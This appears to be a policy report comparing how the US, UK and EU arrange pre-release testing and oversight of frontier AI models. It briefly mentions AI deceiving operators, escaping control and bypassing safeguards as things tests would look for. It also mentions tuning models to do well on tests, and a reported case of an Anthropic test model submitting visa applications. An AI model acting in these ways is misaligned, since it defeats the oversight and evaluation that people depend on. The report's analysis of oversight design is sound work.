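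### What the August framework covers

According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Information about its coverage comes mostly from press reports. The framework reportedly applies to closed models with the most advanced hacking abilities. People familiar with the plans told Politico that it would cover only the top models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones.

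Campus Technology reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft and sent joint comments. They wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, without government interference, and the White House agreed. Some users might therefore try a version of a model before the government has tested it, depending on how the framework defines a release.

In early August the White House was still working out what NIST and CISA would do. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask which agencies would decide whether a model was a national security risk and how a developer could appeal. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days.

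On 4 August the White House told major developers that the framework would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The same day, Cairncross said he wanted the world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). He called it "vital" to the country's AI industry, especially for startups.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defended the exemption in the Washington Examiner article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). The developer of a closed model controls the product and its release, so testers have something definite to examine. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can make thousands of variants, and a test of the original could be out of date within days. Oktenli would rather test the systems that people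 run, including their tools and network access. He also fears that mandatory tests would favour large companies and lead to licensing, but that is a weak objection to covering open models in a voluntary programme.

Zelikow and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Because no one can recall an open model, and its users can remove the safeguards or train it on dangerous material, they thought testing before release was even more important for open models than for closed ones. Testers should remove the safeguards and train the model on data an enemy might use, which would also partly address Oktenli's variants. If the government wants to know what enemies could do with American models, its tests should include the ones they can download.

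It is unclear how much testing has taken place under the framework. In late August Kosiba spoke of "a lot of conversations" with frontier companies, but did not name them or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. Defense One noted that his remarks did not show the programme was fully operating.

### NSPM-11

Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on how defence, intelligence and other security agencies should use AI. It tells them to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from "cautious governance first" to speed of adoption.

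The memorandum also gave the security agencies several jobs that bear on testing:

- By 3 October the NSA's AI Security Center and three departments or offices had to develop partnerships with willing companies. These could include joint red-team exercises, shared intelligence about threats and help with vetting staff.
- By the same date the NSA and the director of national intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The White House would review them before publication, "where appropriate".
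- By early September White House officials had to draw up a plan for secure computing facilities, which should include an AI test range if Congress provides the money.
- The director of national intelligence must give priority to collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States. The memorandum sets no deadline for this.

Work on foreign technology could fill part of the gap left by the August framework. A Chinese developer will not lend the NSA a model a month before release, but American agencies can study it afterwards, as CAISI did with Kimi K3. Intelligence agencies might also learn about models that foreign governments never release.

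NSPM-11 replaced a memorandum that President Biden issued in October 2024. Zelikow and colleagues wrote that the earlier memorandum made the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, "a kind of hub" that could do classified work with the security agencies. NSPM-11 does not mention CAISI, NIST or the Commerce Department, and the commerce secretary is not among the 15 officials Trump addressed it to. CAISI's agreements with developers still allow classified testing, but the centre no longer has a presidential directive giving it a central role in that work.

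### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump gave Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, a broader role in AI policy as chair of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks as members.

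Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. That period began when it adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), so the report is due about 12 February 2027. By early December the task force had set dates for companies to meet, but no findings were publicly known.

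Stan reported that the task force decided at its first meeting to ask the president's science advisers for a report on the risks of AI. The report will cover biosecurity, control over models and cybersecurity, going well beyond the hacking abilities in Order 14409. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

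Clayton and Cairncross also run a working group on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI joined in September. The companies promised stronger internal controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight. The accord has no legal force, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

On 3 December the task force's leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reported that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

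Relying on private auditors is surprising for a task force led by the head of American intelligence. Clayton's time as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission may partly explain it. There he oversaw an organisation through which the financial industry regulates itself. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, expects him to let AI companies set up a similar body.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen proposes using a national laboratory or a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), a non-profit laboratory under long-term contract to a US agency. Its experts would work with the industry's organisation on what to measure, so that national security concerns got enough attention. He does not suggest that his old agency should test all the models. A link between the experts and the industry's organisation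 would be useful if the companies hire auditors without security clearances, who could not see the NSA's classified results. Without it, two groups might test the same model and be unable to compare their findings.

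## Mixed and independent designs

Nguyen's proposal to pair cleared experts with an industry organisation is one of several attempts to avoid a straight choice between a civilian agency and the intelligence agencies. Five such designs are far enough along to compare:

- TRAINS, the taskforce that CAISI leads, already exists.
- A Senate bill would put testing in the Department of Energy.
- The Federation of American Scientists would place non-profit defence laboratories between developers and the NSA.
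- Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants AI companies to fund a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.
- Some states have begun to license or require private evaluators, often called independent verification organisations.

| | Sets the standard | Runs the test | Decides what follows | Tells the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
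| TRAINS | CAISI and the member agencies | CAISI and the member agencies | The developer | CAISI or the developer, with no duty to |
| Senate bill | Energy Department | Energy Department, with cleared outsiders where feasible | The developer, until Congress makes permanent rules | Nobody has to |
| Defence laboratories | NSA and its partner agencies | A non-profit laboratory under contract to the Defense Department | Cleared federal agencies | NIST, on the criteria for trusted partners |
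| FINRA-style body | The body itself | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The developer at first; later a model must pass before US release | Developers, whom the body would encourage to publish details of their models |
| Independent verification organisations, in the most detailed proposal | Lawmakers and standards organisations | A licensed private evaluator | Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers | The evaluator, in a short statement on every evaluation |

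### TRAINS

CAISI chairs TRAINS, and the other agencies supply specialists it could not easily hire. When NIST announced the taskforce in November 2024, its members included ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health, as well as the defence and security agencies. They were to lend experts and equipment, and work together to develop tests, assess risks and mount attacks on models.

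The arrangement suits subjects that no single agency knows enough about. A scientist at a weapons laboratory knows which steps stop most people who try to build a nuclear device. CAISI's staff know how to elicit answers from a model, and its agreements with developers give the taskforce a model to test. Unlike Order 14409, TRAINS also covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

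CAISI chairs TRAINS but cannot make the NSA send its best people or share what they know. NSPM-11 directed the NSA to develop its own partnerships with AI companies, so the agency needs CAISI less than it did when it joined TRAINS. TRAINS has continued to gain member agencies, but their number does not show how much each contributes.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would make testing compulsory and give it to a single civilian department, the Energy Department. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would give the energy secretary 90 days to set up the programme. The department already has cleared weapons scientists and classified computers, and it is less likely than the NSA to want to keep a software flaw secret for its own use.

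The bill covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers could tell whether they had crossed that threshold, which they cannot do with the NSA's classified one. But the bill's threshold measures the computing used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. The secretary could propose a better definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

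Developers would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released a covered system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The rule would also apply to open-source releases, which the White House's August framework leaves out. The programme would offer classified tests, using simulated attackers as skilled as sophisticated real ones. Where feasible, it would also arrange classified assessments by outsiders.

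The bill is strict, but it doesn't require models to pass the tests. A developer complies by taking part and handing over what the department asks for. The department would then send the developer a report on the risks, and the developer could release the model whatever the report found. Within 360 days the secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight, with proposals on licensing, and update the recommendation every year. The secretary would also have to draw up options, including "potential nationalization", for managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

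The department would have to collect data on how likely each system was to escape human control, deceive its operators, help an enemy build weapons, or cause a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Weapons laboratories have no special knowledge of labour markets. The bill's definition of losing control also includes any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", which most chatbots occasionally do.

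In September 2026, the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote on this bill after swarms of AI agents hacked into public websites, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote. But Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, had signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election. Like the House bills, the senators' bill will lapse in early January if Congress has not passed it.

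### Defence laboratories as assessors

Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would leave Order 14409 in place but have the Defense Department choose FFRDCs to assess models before the government decides whether they are covered frontier models. The four candidates Liu names are centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already know the agencies involved.

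Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu borrows this arrangement from FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services for its own use. An outside assessor examines a service, and federal officials then decide whether to authorise it.

The main benefit of Liu's plan would be a second opinion from people who are allowed to see the test. If a model got a low score on the NSA's benchmark because the testers had set up its tools badly, an engineer at a defence laboratory might notice. University professors without a clearance still couldn't see the test, so the plan would improve the checking without opening it to the wider scientific community.

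Liu argues that the laboratories would have no stake in the result, since their agreements with the government restrict outside work and they do not rely on developers for money. But they do rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so a laboratory that called the NSA's threshold unsound would be criticising its own funder.

Time could also be a problem. If the laboratory used 20 of the 30 days the order allows, the agencies would have ten left to check its work and decide. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and money, but thinks both are manageable because the laboratories already have the contracts, secure buildings and staff.

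### An industry-funded standards body

By July 2026, AI companies were complaining that the government's approach was erratic. Export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, and OpenAI had significantly changed a model at the government's request before releasing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Both companies thought the government had overreacted.

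Hassabis wanted something more "systematic" and gave FINRA as his example in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). FINRA is a private organisation that the brokerage industry funds, and it gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates investments.

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (Hassabis, 2026) proposed a body that would choose a set of benchmarks and treat any model above certain scores as "Frontier-class". Developers would at first volunteer such models for review up to 30 days before release, the same maximum as in Order 14409. Once the tests had proved reliable, a Frontier-class model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule could apply to foreign and open models too. Startups and universities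 with weaker models would be exempt.

The body would test for cyber and biological dangers, and for signs that AI agents were deceiving people or trying to bypass their safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. The body would consult developers on the tests at first, but Hassabis wants it eventually to write its own and keep them secret from developers, so that nobody can tune a model to do well on them. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

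Hassabis expects that industry would have to provide most of the money, because the body would need world-class staff and a great deal of computing power. CAISI's $10 million a year would not buy much of either. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX all praised the plan, but praise from the companies being tested is weak evidence in its favor, as it is for CAISI.

The White House was considering something similar. Claims Journal reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator under the SEC, and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Under the plan, AI companies and Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks would jointly set safety standards. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator or what tests it would run.

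The reason for choosing the SEC may be legal. Fortune (2026) pointed out that it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. Any other agency would probably need a new law. The SEC otherwise looks like an odd choice, since it has no particular knowledge of AI, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a public company at the time.

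The plan was reportedly still under review in mid-August, when Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) discussed it in *How to Design a Better AI Regulator*. The White House accord of September was much looser. Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the companies' promises into law over time.

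Stan noted that the companies' outside auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Like Hassabis's plan, the accord relies on the industry, but it has no common test and does not require any model to pass a test.

### Two ways to get national security wrong

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) makes the most useful criticism of the FINRA idea. It accepts that a FINRA-style body under the SEC could be reasonable, but objects to how much the proposals leave undecided. Nguyen came from the NSA and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST, so between them they have worked on both sides of the civilian and classified divide. Their co-author, Kat Duffy, is at the Council on Foreign Relations.

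Unlike FINRA, which examines stockbrokers, a body that tests frontier models would soon learn things that are themselves national security assets. It would also have early access to every leading developer's models, which would make it one of the most attractive targets in the world for foreign spies.

Nguyen and colleagues see two ways this could go wrong. The intelligence agencies might gradually take over the body, turning it from serving the public into "a bespoke, intelligence-community subsidiary" without the protections that surround a real intelligence agency. Or the designers might be so anxious to prevent this that they keep the body away from security work. Dangerous abilities could then go unexamined, and the United States might first learn about them from an enemy.

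Hassabis's plan avoids the second mistake better than the first. It includes federal agencies and the national laboratories from the beginning, but does not settle who would choose the security tests or who could keep the results secret. Classification law complicates this. The government might not be able to classify a private body's own findings, but if the NSA contributed a few of the tasks, it might be able to classify results that the body had expected to publish.

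The plan's funding is also a problem. Nguyen and colleagues compare the plan to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose securities they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by requiring public members of its board to outnumber industry representatives, but the public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. Hassabis wants independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, but does not say whether they would be a majority. His body would also both set the thresholds and run the tests, a combination Liu objects to at the NSA.

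Nguyen and colleagues would split the work into three parts, with separate organisations and separate funding:

- **Specifications.** People who define what "safe" and "tested" mean would take no money from AI companies.
- **Infrastructure.** AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons, so that different evaluators could compare their results.
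- **Evaluation.** Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the tests. RAND could contribute its experience of classified research, for example, and the Center for Democracy & Technology its knowledge of civil rights.

Companies would commit to provide both money and model access for several years, including access to models they use only internally. At present, a company can grant access for one release and refuse it for the next. Under a joint commitment, it could not quietly withdraw the money or the access while continuing to provide the other.

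A small group of people with security clearances within the intelligence agencies would connect the evaluators to secret information about threats. The group would help the evaluators improve their tests, but the government would not write them. Results would come in three tiers: unclassified ratings, findings only the developer could see, and classified details of what the model could do. Nguyen and colleagues want these tiers in place before the first classified finding, "because national-security designations expand when left undefined".

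Suppose the NSA learned that foreign hackers had found a new way into the controllers that run power stations. The cleared group could advise the evaluators to add more tasks involving that kind of controller, without describing the attack. If a model did well on them, the public would see a worse rating, the developer would get a confidential report, and only cleared officials would see how the model's method compared with the hackers'.

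This is a sensible answer to both dangers, but it depends on the cleared group sharing what it knows. An agency that wanted to keep using a flaw could leave it out of its advice, and the evaluators would have no way of knowing. The funding is also uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues insist on "neutral, non-industry money" for the specifications but do not name a source. Congress is the obvious one, but the House bill offers CAISI only $20 million a year for all its work.

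They are also unusually frank about the limits of the tests. Because models change so quickly, they would rather certify a developer's processes and monitoring than individual models. They want the body to state plainly that confidence in its early evaluations is only provisional. If they are right, Hassabis's rule that a model must pass before release should wait until the science is considerably better. He partly accepts this by making the scheme voluntary at first.

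### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation is a licensed private evaluator that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the work among even more bodies than Nguyen and colleagues do. Lawmakers would decide which uses of AI need checking, and standards organisations would write the criteria. An oversight body would license the evaluators, and a separately governed fund would assign them to companies and pay them.

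An evaluation would begin with a written plan stating the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence the evaluator needed. A company could object to a request for information and suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator would settle the matter. If the company still withheld something important, the evaluator could report that there was not enough evidence to reach a conclusion. This is a good rule because a company could not then pass by hiding its worst results.

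The company could respond to the final findings and fix the problems, after which the evaluator would test again. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, and the public would get a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. Kalkar and colleagues regard the findings as evidence, so the evaluator would not decide whether to release a product. Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would make their own decisions.

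The fund is the most important part of the design. Before 2008, a bank that failed to get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. AI companies that choose their own auditors could do the same, and Kalkar and colleagues warn that the White House accord "risks cheapening" independent verification. In their system, the law would require companies to pay into the fund, but the companies could not pick the evaluator. They could object to one only if it had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications. The evaluator's pay would not depend on a favourable result or increase with the number of failures it found.

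Drug companies pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, and public companies pay for the board that oversees their financial auditors. An industry can therefore pay for scrutiny without choosing who does it, as long as the law makes the payments compulsory.

Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies the plan needs, including the fund and the organisations that would certify evaluators, do not yet exist or have no mandate for this work. The process may also be too slow. They cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading developers, and they would limit each finding to the version tested. Bidding, planning, testing, a company's response and a second test could easily take longer than two months, by which time the developer might have replaced the model.

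It also addresses a somewhat different problem. Kalkar and colleagues think that most proposals focus too much on catastrophic risks from frontier models. They want evaluators to look at everyday uses too, such as AI tutors in schools and tools that screen job applicants. They set out detailed rules for protecting trade secrets but give little attention to how an evaluator would learn about secret threats. Without changes, the system could lead to the second mistake that Nguyen and colleagues describe. But evaluators would hold licences for particular kinds of work, so the oversight body could create a category for laboratories with cleared staff.

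Some of the authors run their own evaluation projects and could benefit from guaranteed funding. That is no reason to dismiss the plan, but people other than the authors should check the fees.

Several states have acted before most of these institutions exist. In May 2026, Connecticut passed a law for a pilot scheme with up to five approved evaluators. Companies that pass an evaluation can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. California's law, from September, lets evaluators seek recognition from a state agency but does not require developers to use them.

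In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to have an assessment every six months. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which Kalkar and colleagues criticise for setting too high a threshold for government action. Under the draft, the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Many serious findings would fall below that threshold, and the developer would decide how to respond to them.

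Illinois has gone furthest. From 2028, its law will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit of catastrophic risks. The auditors must be "competent" and financially independent of the developers, but the law does not specify who will decide whether they meet these requirements.

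## Where Britain, the EU and other governments have placed their testers

Other governments have already tried some of these arrangements. Britain put its testers in a civilian department and brought in people from the intelligence services, but gave the testers no legal powers. The European Union has a civilian regulator that can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses, but it has no intelligence agency of its own. Both cases are useful evidence for Americans who doubt that CAISI could learn what the intelligence agencies know.

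### Britain's civilian institute

The British government set up UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, in 2023. Its website still describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it has no separate legal existence, and ministers can rename, move or close it without a new law. Its exact place in government has become less clear, though all the departments involved are civilian. By October 2026 there was a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was announcing the institute's work through the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

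The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan's written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). A government spokesperson called it the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", as AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported in September. A month later, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promised it another £120 million to test new systems and develop technical standards. The Treasury's entry for the institute gives no period for spending the money, but even spread over ten years, the new money alone would exceed CAISI's $10 million a year.

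The institute began as the AI Safety Institute. The government changed "Safety" to "Security" on 14 February 2025, nearly four months before Lutnick took "safety" out of the American centre's name. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", according to SC Magazine UK. These included cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. Security Matters reported that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the institute had focused on security from the start.

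The institute also gained new partners. Computer Weekly reported that it would assess frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. It would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and share a new team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the technology industry, disliked the defence partnership. Its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* described the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, and warned that the models' own security flaws could put national security at risk. This inference went well beyond the government's announcement, which was of a partnership to assess risks, but one organisation can easily both assess models and use them, as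 the NSA does.

### GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre

Adam Beaumont became UK AISI's interim director after serving as chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency and the NSA's closest counterpart. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, the institute confirmed the appointment only after a journalist asked. Transformer expected him to strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. His official biography, *Interim Director*, says he had also led an AI research laboratory and advised on security policy in London and Washington.

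He did not stay permanently. Henry de Zoete was director by September 2026, and the heading of *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) shows that he shared the job with Nate Burnikell in November. For a time, a man who knew GCHQ's view of the threat from the inside ran a civilian testing body, and it remained civilian after he left. This partly answers the objection that civilians cannot know enough about real attackers, but outsiders have no way to check how much GCHQ shares with the institute about current attacks.

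The institute's work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more visible. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, but it also publicly advises businesses and public services. In October 2026 it was one of four bodies that issued the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The NCSC and the institute were working on how the government should respond to serious AI-agent incidents, which could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

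This part of the British arrangement would be hard to copy in the United States. The NSA holds the classified intelligence, while CISA advises hospitals, so a CAISI director who wanted both kinds of help would have to go to two agencies under different cabinet secretaries. GCHQ is also a civilian agency that answers to the foreign secretary, not the Ministry of Defence, so British ministers could bring intelligence staff into testing without giving the military a larger role.

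The institute also has better access to the head of government than CAISI does. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then became the institute's vice-chair and the security adviser to an AI taskforce that reports to the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Under the proposal for CAISI+, similar access would have to be written into law. Britain created this access by appointing one person to two jobs, and a later prime minister could just as easily give those jobs to different people.

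### What the institute publishes and withholds

In 2026 the institute published a comparison of how well open-weight and closed models could carry out cyberattacks. The open models, which included the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had come out four to seven months after closed models that performed about as well. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

If a closed model with a new hacking ability comes out in January and the pattern holds, a model about as good will become available for anyone to download sometime between May and August. A hospital or a bank can plan around that timeline more easily than around a test score. This delay also roughly limits how much extra time Cairncross can hope to give American defenders through early access to closed models.

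The comparison does not show whether any of these models is dangerous, since an open model could match an older closed one that was fairly harmless. The result also depends on the tasks the institute chose, and models that do equally well on short tests might differ in a long attack on a real network. Still, the American process mostly leaves this question aside, because the White House's August framework exempts open-weight models. The British testers also did not need a developer's permission, because the weights were already public.

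The institute publishes some work very unlike what a signals intelligence agency would normally publish, including a study in the journal *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people and a Frontier AI Trends Report.

The institute keeps more of its findings private when it tests a product before release, and the public knows about its work on ChatGPT Agent only through OpenAI's account. Some of this secrecy is necessary, but the institute also needs the companies' goodwill to get access to their next models, which gives it a reason to be tactful about their failures.

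On 13 October 2026, the institute's representatives gave evidence in public to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee alongside senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Earlier in the session, the committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, and then from four companies. Members of Parliament could therefore ask the companies how they worked with the institute before questioning the institute.

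### Access without a legal right

No statute lets UK AISI demand access to a model. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

By then the institute had already had trouble getting models. Although it tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026, Politico reported later that month that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An American official said these were "American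 companies" and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had finished with the model first. Anthropic appears to have done as the White House asked. It did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it described as available only to some American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to three more models released on 22 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

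On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the decision, so American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan told Parliament that his government had been working with the developers and the Americans to keep the institute's access. The talks included meetings at the United Nations General Assembly and at a gathering of AI developers that the king hosted in Scotland. Narayan confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, not the four models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

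The dispute had little to do with whether the British testers were civilians. They had money, staff and ties to the intelligence services, but still could not count on seeing a model if its developer's home government objected. An American tester would not face a foreign government's objection, because the leading Western developers are in the United States. CAISI's problem is with its own White House, which other governments also have to worry about. The more those governments depend on White House permission, the harder it may be for them to publish results that embarrass an American company.

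In two pilot programmes, Britain's Government Cyber Unit used frontier AI models to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments and other participating bodies.

### Parliament's request for an AI bill

On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill and a single AI regulator. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted the regulator to set policy, monitor performance and have "the teeth to ensure enforcement" (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Most of the harms described in the committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) come from ordinary uses of AI, not from unreleased models. They include sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, automated discipline at work and face recognition in public places. The committee also complains that developers can pass liability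 to the smaller organisations that use their products.

Speakers at an event in Parliament a week earlier had addressed UK AISI more directly, asking for a statutory footing for the institute and licences for advanced AI, according to *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026). The Business Committee's report in November then listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, a power to stop a release and a duty on developers to report incidents.

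Ministers have not ruled out legislation. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said on 12 October. He was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords and protects services such as hospitals and water supplies. The changes could improve the reporting of AI incidents and near misses, but as he described them, they would not give UK AISI a right to test a model. By December the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

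In his speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because nobody had the capability to enforce them. This is a good argument for expert institutions, but the four inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill, whereas UK AISI, with more than 100 specialists, has to be invited in.

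Even a strong British law would have limits. The Business Committee points out that most of the best models come from American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could ban companies from selling untested models in Britain, but a company could respond by not releasing its model there.

### The EU's AI Office

The European Union is trying something close to this in a larger market. Under its AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can ask a developer for documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model itself. It can then require changes or restrict the model's sale in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August.

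A developer also risks a fine if it refuses to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation. For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can threaten a comparable penalty. The developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel or reduce it, so the Office would have to defend its reasons to judges.

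The Act puts the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They therefore do much of the routine testing, and the Office checks whether it is good enough.

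The EU AI Office is weakest in security knowledge. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and the AI Act does not change this. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It also creates a scientific panel that can alert the Office when it suspects a model poses a serious risk across the EU. Member states sit on a board that advises the Commission, so a French or German agency that learned of a new kind of attack could pass on a warning through it. But no member state has to supply information if it thinks disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

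A tester in this position can hire good hackers and chemists, including some who used to work for intelligence agencies, but it would probably be slower to learn what foreign governments are trying now. TRAINS and Beaumont's appointment were both ways to reduce that delay. The Office has no equally close partner to turn to for this knowledge.

### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

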